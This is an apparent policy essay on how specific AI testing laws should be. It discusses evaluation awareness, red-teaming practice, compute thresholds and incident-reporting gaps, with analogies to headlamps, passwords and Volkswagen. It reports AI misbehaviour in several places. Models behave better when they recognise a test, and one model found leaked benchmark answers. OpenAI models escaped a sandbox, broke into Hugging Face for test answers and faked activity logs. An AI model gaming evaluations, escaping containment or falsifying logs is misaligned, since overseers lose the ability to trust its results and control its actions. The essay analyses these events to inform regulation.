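Figures on how often models recognise tests are harder to interpret. In a test by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade site Forkast. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but mention it less. Anthropic tries to address this problem by examining a model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the results from the company's documentation. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2,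 against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

Two studies from November 2026 looked at that question and seem at first to disagree. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

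The other study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task that tempts a model to cheat. When the researcher added one line describing the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

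The results may be more consistent than they appear. The added line says that behaviour is being measured, so it reveals something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose is what matters. The direction of the bias is less settled. OpenAI's tests made its models look worse than they were in use, while a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have made it look better, so a regulator could not correct for the bias simply by adding a margin.

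Familiar tests are the most likely to become unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information online. In some cases Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and obtained the answers, so its score didn't reflect search skill alone. A test written into a statute would be very public, so its answers could leak in the same way.

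One response is to make tests look like ordinary work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes replaying recent real conversations, with personal details removed, to see how a new model would respond. The company did this partly because models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The method keeps the test material current, but only a company with many users has the conversations, so an independent tester would need the developer's help.

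### How fast the models themselves improve

Testing methods change partly because models do, and the best recent evidence on how fast models are changing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

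METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on its main index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

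Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The tasks also had clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

If the estimate is roughly right, a benchmark that would have stayed difficult for two years at the old pace now becomes too easy in about one. That supports the premise for benchmarks and pass marks, but it is little evidence about the rest of testing. To assess the newest models, for example, METR's staff asked for internal records and interviewed employees, much as an accountant or a mine inspector might have done decades ago.

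### Is there an agreed method?

Experts agreed early on that AI companies should test their models for danger. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 specialists at AI companies, universities and campaign groups, and 51 replied. Of these, 98 per cent agreed that leading developers should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and the same share agreed that developers should commission external red teams before releasing powerful models. People who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply, but agreement this strong would probably hold in a more representative sample.

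The respondents agreed that developers should commission red teams, but this does not settle what the teams should do. Schuett and colleagues themselves wrote that best practices "have not yet emerged".

Feffer and colleagues compared the six exercises, surveyed the research literature, and found that people used "red-teaming" to mean very different things. Some exercises looked for any harmful behaviour, and others for a particular threat. Some had a single round, while in others the team used the first results to decide where to look next. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour the testers had found. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning a show of safety without much substance. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but regulators relying on public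 information would have had the same limited evidence.

The US government was using the word just as loosely. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. The definition did not specify which flaws mattered, who should be on the team or what should happen to the findings, and Feffer and colleagues called it "strikingly vague".

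Later work has added experience without producing a consensus. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws eight lessons from Microsoft's red-teaming operations but says many questions remain about how to conduct them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that testers concentrate on technical weaknesses in models and neglect decades of lessons from cybersecurity. Ganguli and colleagues left several questions open in 2022, including what constitutes a successful attempt. Researchers were still publishing on that question in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* appeared.

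This makes it risky to prescribe one method by law. But a law that requires only "red-teaming" does not require very much if the term can mean either an afternoon with crowdworkers or several months with microbiologists.

### A rule from 2023, read again in 2026

Suppose a careful legislator had sat down in late 2023 to write a detailed testing rule, using the research then available. It might have looked like this:

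1. Before a developer releases a model, a red team that includes outside experts in weapons and cybersecurity must test it.
2. The developer must give the team at least four weeks, and access to the model both with and without its safety guardrails.
3. The team must make at least 10,000 attempts to obtain harmful text, in written conversations of up to ten turns.
4. Three reviewers must judge each attempt. The model passes if fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeed.
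5. The developer must run a public benchmark of harmful questions, named in the law, and publish the score.
6. The developer must keep a record of every attempt and send the regulator a report.
7. The developer must fix serious faults, and the team must then test the model again.

| Clause | Does it still make sense in 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside experts | Yes, but the timing is wrong | Testers still need expert knowledge. OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble during internal use, which a duty that applies only before release could miss. |
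| 2. Time and access | Yes, apart from the number | Access still limits what a team can find. Four weeks may be too short for agents that work for hours at a time. |
| 3. 10,000 conversations | No | It covers what a model writes and ignores what an agent does. A model can also generate the attempts cheaply. |
| 4. Pass mark | No | Reviewers disagree about success, and the rate depends on how hard the team tries and on whether the model recognises the test. |
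| 5. Named benchmark | No | Answers leak, and models recognise well-known tests. |
| 6. Records | Yes | For agents, the record has to include actions as well as text. |
| 7. Repairs and retesting | Yes | The new test must differ from the old one, or the developer may fix only the faults already found. |

The count of four lasting clauses out of seven doesn't measure anything, because another legislator would have chosen different clauses. Agents that work for hours and models that recognise tests were hard to foresee in 2023, but other problems were already visible. Perez and colleagues had generated half a million test questions by machine in early 2022, so a minimum of 10,000 attempts was never much of a burden. Ganguli and colleagues had shown the same year that reviewers disagree about success, and that a safeguard can do well on fixed prompts and fail against people. The attempt count,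 the pass mark and the benchmark were therefore doubtful when our legislator wrote them. Fast research made them worse, but a well-advised drafter could have left them out.

The executive order's definition has lasted better than the hypothetical rule because it doesn't specify how to test a system, so it applies to agents as easily as to chatbots.

### What stays and what changes

The parts of red-teaming that have changed since 2022 are mostly techniques and measurements:

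- the tools, from people typing by hand to models that write attacks and read through the results
- the types of attack, which have to follow what models can do
- the benchmarks, which become too easy, leak or become recognisable
- the pass marks, which depend on all of these

The requirements for the people and organisation around the test have stayed the same. A red team has to be competent in the risk it is looking for, independent enough to report bad news, and given adequate access and time. Somebody has to keep records that others can check, and the developer has to act on what the team finds. In January 2024, Feffer and colleagues offered a bank of questions for planning an exercise. Most of them cover these requirements, such as who is on the team and why, what resources and access they have, who will see the report, and who is responsible for fixes. Those questions still apply when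 testing an agent that works for twelve hours.

Independent review has proved useful for reasons unrelated to the latest attack. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Both reviews depended on outsiders having access to private material, and a rule requiring such access would not have needed updating between May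 and November.

The stable elements, such as competent testers and adequate time, are easier to name than to measure, though. The crowdworkers of 2022 could judge whether a chatbot had been rude, but nobody would let them certify that a model cannot help with a pathogen. An hour might have been adequate for a short chat, whereas METR's staff needed eleven weeks at Anthropic. A statute can keep the words "competent" and "adequate" for decades, but only if somebody keeps deciding what they currently require.

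The list of risks to test for has changed over years, whereas benchmarks can stop being useful within months. The most common attacks in the 2022 exercise concerned discrimination, hate speech and violence. Anthropic's 2023 exercise on Claude 2 tested for national security risks, and its legislative proposal of June 2026 also covers loss of control and automated research. An agency that took two years to revise a rule might keep up with changes to this list, but it would have little chance of keeping up with benchmarks.

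## How does a specific rule go out of date, and what harm does it then do?

A specific rule can fail in at least five ways as its subject changes. The quantity it measures may stop tracking the danger, or its definitions may leave out events its drafters didn't foresee. It may forbid a better method or keep a poor one in use. Companies may also pass its tests while defeating its purpose. Some rules fail because they were badly drafted or because nobody could amend them in time, and those faults have remedies other than making rules less specific. The pacing argument, however, treats all these failures as a consequence of being specific.

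### Compute thresholds

An AI law has to define which models it covers, and several do so with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law applies to a model. The unit is a single arithmetical operation. For a language model, engineers estimate the total like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), which took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

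President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the European threshold covered the best models of the day and the American one was a little above them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both adopted its figure, as did Illinois in 2026.

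Legislators used the number of operations in a training run as a proxy for danger because larger runs had fairly reliably produced more capable models, and because only rich companies could afford them. A computation threshold is also easy to apply. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, includes criteria for future changes to the threshold. State officials must favour definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. A test of dangerous abilities would fail the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

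Better training methods weaken the measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that rate has continued since Biden's order, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 now needs about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the European line. If the halving takes fourteen months, the model needs about 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are rough because the estimate rests on data up to 2023, but there is at least one clear example. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, on a base model that had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. On mathematics and coding, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available.

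Developers also spend more computation after the main training run than they used to. The drafters in California and New York partly anticipated this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score), but they did not count the computation a model uses while it works. Recent models reason at length before they answer and often do better with more time, so a developer can make a model more capable without raising its count.

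The threshold will also cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws limit this effect by reserving their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a very efficient and dangerous model could still escape those duties, and a large company would have to publish reports on models that had become ordinary.

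An outdated threshold does limited harm if somebody can change it. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer with a model above it can argue that the model is not one. In California, the Department of Technology must review the threshold every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend a change to legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complained that the act "lacks updateability". Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this with New York, where a regulator can make rules. But New York's figure is also in the statute, and courts do not usually let an agency rewrite a statutory definition.

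California had considered a more flexible design in the vetoed SB 1047, under which a state body would have set the computation threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Trump administration's 2026 order on voluntary oversight of frontier models went further. Crowell & Moring report that it contains no figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can then change the threshold quickly, but a developer cannot find it by reading the order.

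The drafters knew that computation was a crude measure and had decent reasons for using it. Their avoidable mistake was writing a figure that would predictably go out of date into a law that only a legislature can change.

### An incident outside the definition

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

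SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In outline, the four kinds of incident are:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The term covers only single incidents with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
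3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the list a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. The first three kinds require actual harm of a sort that did not happen, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

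An incident of the fourth kind is reportable only if it meets all three elements. On deception, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might just have used every available means to solve their task, and the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide what they did. More evidence emerged in August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

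Lawyers and reporters disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the law's wording supports them. The exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a controlled setting.

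The remaining requirement, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet, is that the incident show a material increase in catastrophic risk. A break-in that did little damage falls far short of 50 deaths, so a developer that preferred to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument, although one could reply that a model able to do this unprompted is obviously more dangerous than people had assumed. The requirement is also circular, because a government collects incident reports partly to find out whether risk has increased, yet the developer must establish that before it has any duty to report.

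The state reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in identical terms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), their definitions of catastrophic risk are also nearly the same. Neither state's law takes effect until 1 January 2027, so neither could have applied in July.

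Legislators had already considered better wording. New York's original bill of June 2025, summarised in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. Both describe the Hugging Face incident well. A developer would still have needed demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody would have had to prove deception. New York dropped this definition when it aligned its law with California's.

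SB 1047 had used much the same definition in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger" it. Wiener is hardly neutral, since he wrote both California bills and was running for Congress at the time, but the wording makes his claim plausible. The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is sensible, but a legislature could pursue it without making bodily injury the threshold for reporting.

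The EU AI Act has a similar gap for a different reason. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, drafters wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with a particular use, and negotiators did not adapt it when they added general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. The only part of the definition that plausibly fits the Hugging Face incident is "serious harm to property", and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission addressed this in guidelines that interpret serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. But the guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public library of software packages.

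On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, who warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that the protections might be necessary.

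OpenAI's request would close the gap that its own models exposed, but it defines a serious incident in terms that closely match that case. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape might not count as a serious incident, because it did not obviously compromise anyone's confidential information.

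LawAI recommends requiring developers to report a broader list of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not they cause harm. LawAI would also apply this duty to all of a frontier developer's models. SB 53 currently covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was one of them.

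LawAI's list is more specific than the clause it would replace. A developer can more easily tell whether a model got out of its test environment than whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". The Hugging Face case is therefore poor evidence that reporting rules should be vaguer. The drafters had set the harm threshold too high and added a condition that was too uncertain.

California has also found the definition hard to change. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom defended SB 53 to Mission Local as "designed to be updated", but the yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not the definition of a critical safety incident. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom asked officials to recommend an updated definition that would include loss of control. Governor of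 California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November, including broader incident reporting. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, about six months after the breach.

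### Headlamps that were too good for the rule

People are no better off with a rule that fails to cover an event than with no rule, and they can be worse off if the rule forbids an improvement.

Ordinary headlights have a high beam, which lights the road well but dazzles other drivers, and a dimmer low beam, which doesn't dazzle them. An adaptive driving beam uses a camera to find other vehicles and dims only the part of the light that would hit them. Audi was selling cars with one in Europe by 2013. American drivers could not have it, because the federal lighting standard recognised only high and low beams, with brightness limits for each, and a beam that was bright in some places and dim in others fitted neither category.

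Toyota petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, to change the standard in 2013. NHTSA proposed an amendment in October 2018. In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to finish within two years, and the agency issued the final rule in February 2022, almost nine years after the petition. Even then, carmakers could not simply switch on their European systems, because the American tests were different.

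The delay probably led to deaths, although nobody can say how many. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and the American Automobile Association found in 2019 that European adaptive beams were up to 86 per cent better at lighting the road than American low beams. NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from a standard in some circumstances, but only for 2,500 vehicles a year, too few to be much use to a company as large as Toyota.

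The same standard had delayed an improvement before. From 1968 it required sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit, and NHTSA allowed lamps with replaceable bulbs only in 1983. Drivers benefit from specific limits on glare, because otherwise each manufacturer would decide how much is reasonable. But the standard caused problems by specifying the kinds of beam as well as the result. The 2022 rule moved partway towards regulating the result, with a track test that measures how much light reaches other vehicles. Better drafting in 1968 would have helped, but a quicker way to amend the standard would have helped more, because nobody then could have foreseen a headlamp with a camera.

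This kind of failure is less likely in a law on red-teaming. The lighting standard restricted what companies could sell, whereas a duty to test normally sets a minimum, so a developer that invents a better test can legally run it alongside the required one. Running the outdated test still wastes money and experts' time, which may be a serious problem when few people can judge a model's advice on pathogens.

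### The ninety-day password

For years, many office workers had to change their passwords every 90 days. The idea goes back at least to a US Defense Department guideline of 1985, which calculated the chance that an attacker would guess a password during its lifetime:

P = L × R ÷ S

P is the probability of a correct guess, L the password's lifetime, R the number of guesses an attacker can make per day, and S the number of possible passwords. Halving L halves P. The arithmetic is right if each password is random, and the guideline recommended machine-generated passwords.

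People who choose their own passwords tend to make small changes when told to replace them, such as turning "Autumn2009!" into "Winter2009!" or adding a digit. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured the effect in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change them every three months. An attacker who knew a previous password could guess the new one within five attempts for 17 per cent of accounts. If the attacker also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords, the researchers' program could break 41 per cent of the new ones in about three seconds each. Frequent changes therefore gave much less protection than the formula predicted, and they encouraged people to choose weak passwords that were easy to alter.

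Britain's government security advisers recommended against routine password changes in 2015. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many organisations copy, did the same in June 2017. Bill Burr, who had written NIST's 2004 guidance, told the *Wall Street Journal* that summer that he regretted much of it. He had found little data on real passwords and relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s.

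The rule survived in places that had copied it. The payment card industry's security standard, which binds shops through their contracts with banks and card companies, required password changes every 90 days. It offered no alternative until March 2022, and the old version remained valid until March 2024, almost seven years after NIST had changed its advice. Auditors had little reason to object, since it is far easier to check whether a system forces people to change their passwords than whether the passwords are any good.

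Specificity was partly to blame, because people can easily copy a precise interval without the reasoning behind it. But no legislature had to act to change the advice, which came from guidance and private standards. People usually recommend these because they are quick to revise, yet the advice lasted long after the evidence had turned against it. NIST could correct its own document, but it couldn't correct other organizations' contracts and checklists.

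A weak AI benchmark could similarly become entrenched through insurers, large customers and auditors without ever appearing in a statute. A rule would be easier to retire if it stated its assumptions and set a date for checking them. The password rule, for example, assumed that each new password would be unrelated to the previous one.

### Passing the test at Volkswagen

American regulators tested cars' exhaust in a laboratory, on rollers, with a fixed and published pattern of speeds. This was sensible when they designed it in the 1970s, because every car faced the same test and anyone could repeat it. But by the 2000s cars had computers that could recognise the pattern.

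Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the official test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing the software in about 480,000 cars in the United States, and the company soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. That year, Barrett and colleagues estimated that the excess pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

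Independent road tests, rather than the official tests, exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The engineers, who had not set out to catch anyone, published their results in May 2014. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had far exceeded the limit. Regulators then began questioning the company, which confessed after more than a year of evasion.

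Volkswagen broke the law even though its cars passed the test, because American law combines numerical limits with a general ban on "defeat devices", meaning parts or software that weaken pollution controls in normal driving. Prosecutors therefore didn't need a rule describing Volkswagen's particular method, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Other carmakers exploited Europe's test for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide more or less legally, for example by testing cars with unusually favourable tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015. As a result, buyers spent more on fuel than they had been led to expect, and governments overestimated their progress on climate change.

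The weakness was in the test, which companies could predict in every detail. The limit on nitrogen oxides was highly specific, but it had not gone out of date. Regulators had plenty of warning. In 1998, makers of truck engines paid $83.4 million in penalties over software that raised emissions at motorway speeds, but the EPA then concentrated its road testing on trucks and did little on cars.

AI testers have a similar problem with models that recognise evaluations, except that nobody at the company has to write the cheating software. A developer could run a required test honestly and still report a result that does not hold in ordinary use.

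The EPA could fix its test without a new law because its regulations already allowed it to test cars under any conditions drivers might reasonably encounter. A week after accusing Volkswagen, it wrote to all carmakers to say it would start doing so, and Christopher Grundler, the official in charge, refused to tell them what the new tests would be. Europe, however, had to change its rules, and from September 2017 it required new types of car to pass a test on real roads as well as one in the laboratory.

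## When should a law state a rule, and when a principle?

The American law that Volkswagen broke combined a rule, the limit on nitrogen oxides, with a principle, the ban on defeat devices. Legal scholars have argued for decades about which parts of a law should be rules and which should be principles. Their answers depend mainly on how often similar cases come up, who knows enough to decide them, and how easy the text is to change.

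### Deciding before or after people act

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from principles, which he calls standards, by when someone works out what the law requires in a particular situation. Officials do this before people act if the law states a rule, and a court or regulator does it afterwards if the law states a principle. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a principle takes more work to use, because people have to predict what a judge will think, or pay a lawyer to. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

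Rules tend to suit frequent, similar cases, and principles tend to suit rare or unusual ones. Suppose a country has 5,000 public swimming pools. Officials can study chlorine once and publish a required level for every pool manager to follow. If the law required only "reasonably clean" water, each manager would have to find out how much chlorine was enough. But if just one pool used an unusual system of filtering plants, officials would gain little by studying it in advance, and might as well wait and judge its manager if swimmers fell ill.

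By that reasoning, principles seem to suit frontier AI, because a few companies release a few frontier models a year, and a method that brings out one model's full abilities may not work on the next. But a principle becomes specific only when somebody applies it. Courts explain what reasonable care means by deciding lawsuits, and they will seldom get to do this if AI disasters are rare. A developer could then spend years guessing what "adequate testing" means. A regulator that reviewed every developer's tests could explain it sooner, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

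Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. Officials can write an elaborate rule, and a court can apply a principle crudely, so the common comparison of a crude rule with a subtle principle doesn't show that principles fit the facts better. Objecting that a testing rule would be too simple for AI is therefore not enough on its own, though the objection is much stronger if officials do not yet know enough to write a better one.

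Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the case for general law much further and argues that legislators rarely need to write new laws for a technology. He thinks the existing law of contract, fraud and negligence can deal with AI, and judges can adapt it case by case. He doubts that legislators can gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need to write good technology rules. He also expects large companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and agencies to find the rules too hard to update.

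Dickinson's history of panics, from the printing press to ChatGPT, is decent evidence that people overreact to new inventions, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risks. Courts regularly hear defamation and consumer fraud cases and can usually order the wrongdoer to compensate the victim, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. The history also includes the panic over lifts, which ended long ago, though many countries still inspect lifts by law.

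### How precise should a rule be?

In 1983 Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, imagined an official deciding when airline pilots should have to stop flying. The official wants pilots to retire when the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of training a replacement, and could write this down in three ways:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly one if they pose an "unreasonable risk of an accident".
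- Nobody may fly one if they fall into a forbidden category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements.

Diver judges such wording by three qualities. It is transparent if readers agree on what the words mean, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the official wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy 61-year-old pilots and lets some unhealthy 55-year-olds keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" matches the official's purpose in theory, but two doctors could disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but applying them would take a lot of work.

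Compromises don't remove the difficulty. The official could exempt pilots over 60 who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes. That exemption would be clear, but it would pick out athletes, who are not necessarily safe pilots. The birthday rule is a real one that the US aviation regulator adopted in 1959. Airline pilots had to retire at 60 until Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.

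Diver then compares how many people will comply with each version, how often its wording will give the wrong result, and how expensive it is to write and apply. Diver notes that officials can amend a rule once they discover its faults, but amendment is costly and society bears the losses in the meantime. Because these factors vary, the best degree of precision differs from rule to rule, and Diver distrusts generalisations about it.

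A sensible law on AI testing might be precise about what testers must record and looser about how they decide that a model is safe enough. Precision is useful where people can easily hide a violation, and a developer could easily hide that it had rushed its tests. A precise duty to keep records would make that harder. Regulators need more flexibility when a wrong decision would do great harm, such as releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Diver also observes that regulators write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, because a licence requires a prediction about something large and complicated. Deciding to release a frontier model requires the same kind of prediction.

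Vague wording can also have political causes. Diver expects large groups of lawmakers to prefer it because members who disagree about the details can still vote for the same text. An AI law may therefore be vague even though its drafters could have made it precise.

Vagueness doesn't always favour companies either. In 1980 a US Senate committee's staff complained that vague standards gave the official who approved new banks "unbridled discretion". ACUS, a federal body that advises American agencies on their procedures, generally favoured precision and urged several agencies in the 1970s to put their policies into rules. An AI developer might also want precise rules if a regulator could otherwise decide what "adequate" means.

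### Means, results and management

Legislators also have to decide what a requirement should specify. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long distinguished requirements about means, results and management. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, a law about means might require the cook to store meat below a certain temperature. A law about results might limit the bacteria in the food served. A law about management would require the owner to work out where food could become contaminated, write a plan to prevent it, and check that the staff follow the plan.

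In 2003 Coglianese and David Lazer argued that management requirements are most useful when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and officials cannot easily measure the results. Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They compare fixed rules to roadside guardrails, which work only if somebody knows in advance where the road will go. A leash lets a dog explore, but a person has to keep hold of it. Similarly, they want AI companies to be free to explore but required to keep monitoring their systems during training, testing and use.

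Their main reason is that AI varies so much. It includes film recommenders, skin cancer detectors and chatbots, and developers keep changing how they build them. Regulators have to generalise, which is difficult when the products, the harms and the causes of harm all vary. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using racial data to train AI. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might prevent its developer from noticing.

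They accept tests with a pass mark in some cases. They think a law could reasonably require an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same test as any other brake, because a brake's purpose is clear. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has no single purpose to test.

This argument is convincing for AI as a whole but less so for catastrophic risks from frontier models. A law about whether models can help someone make a pathogen doesn't need to cover film recommendations, and it involves few companies and few risks. Specifying good means is still hard, because attacks and models change. A requirement about results ("the model must not give significant help with biological weapons") may be the most natural choice, but checking whether a developer had met it would take a reliable test, so legislators would still have to define good testing.

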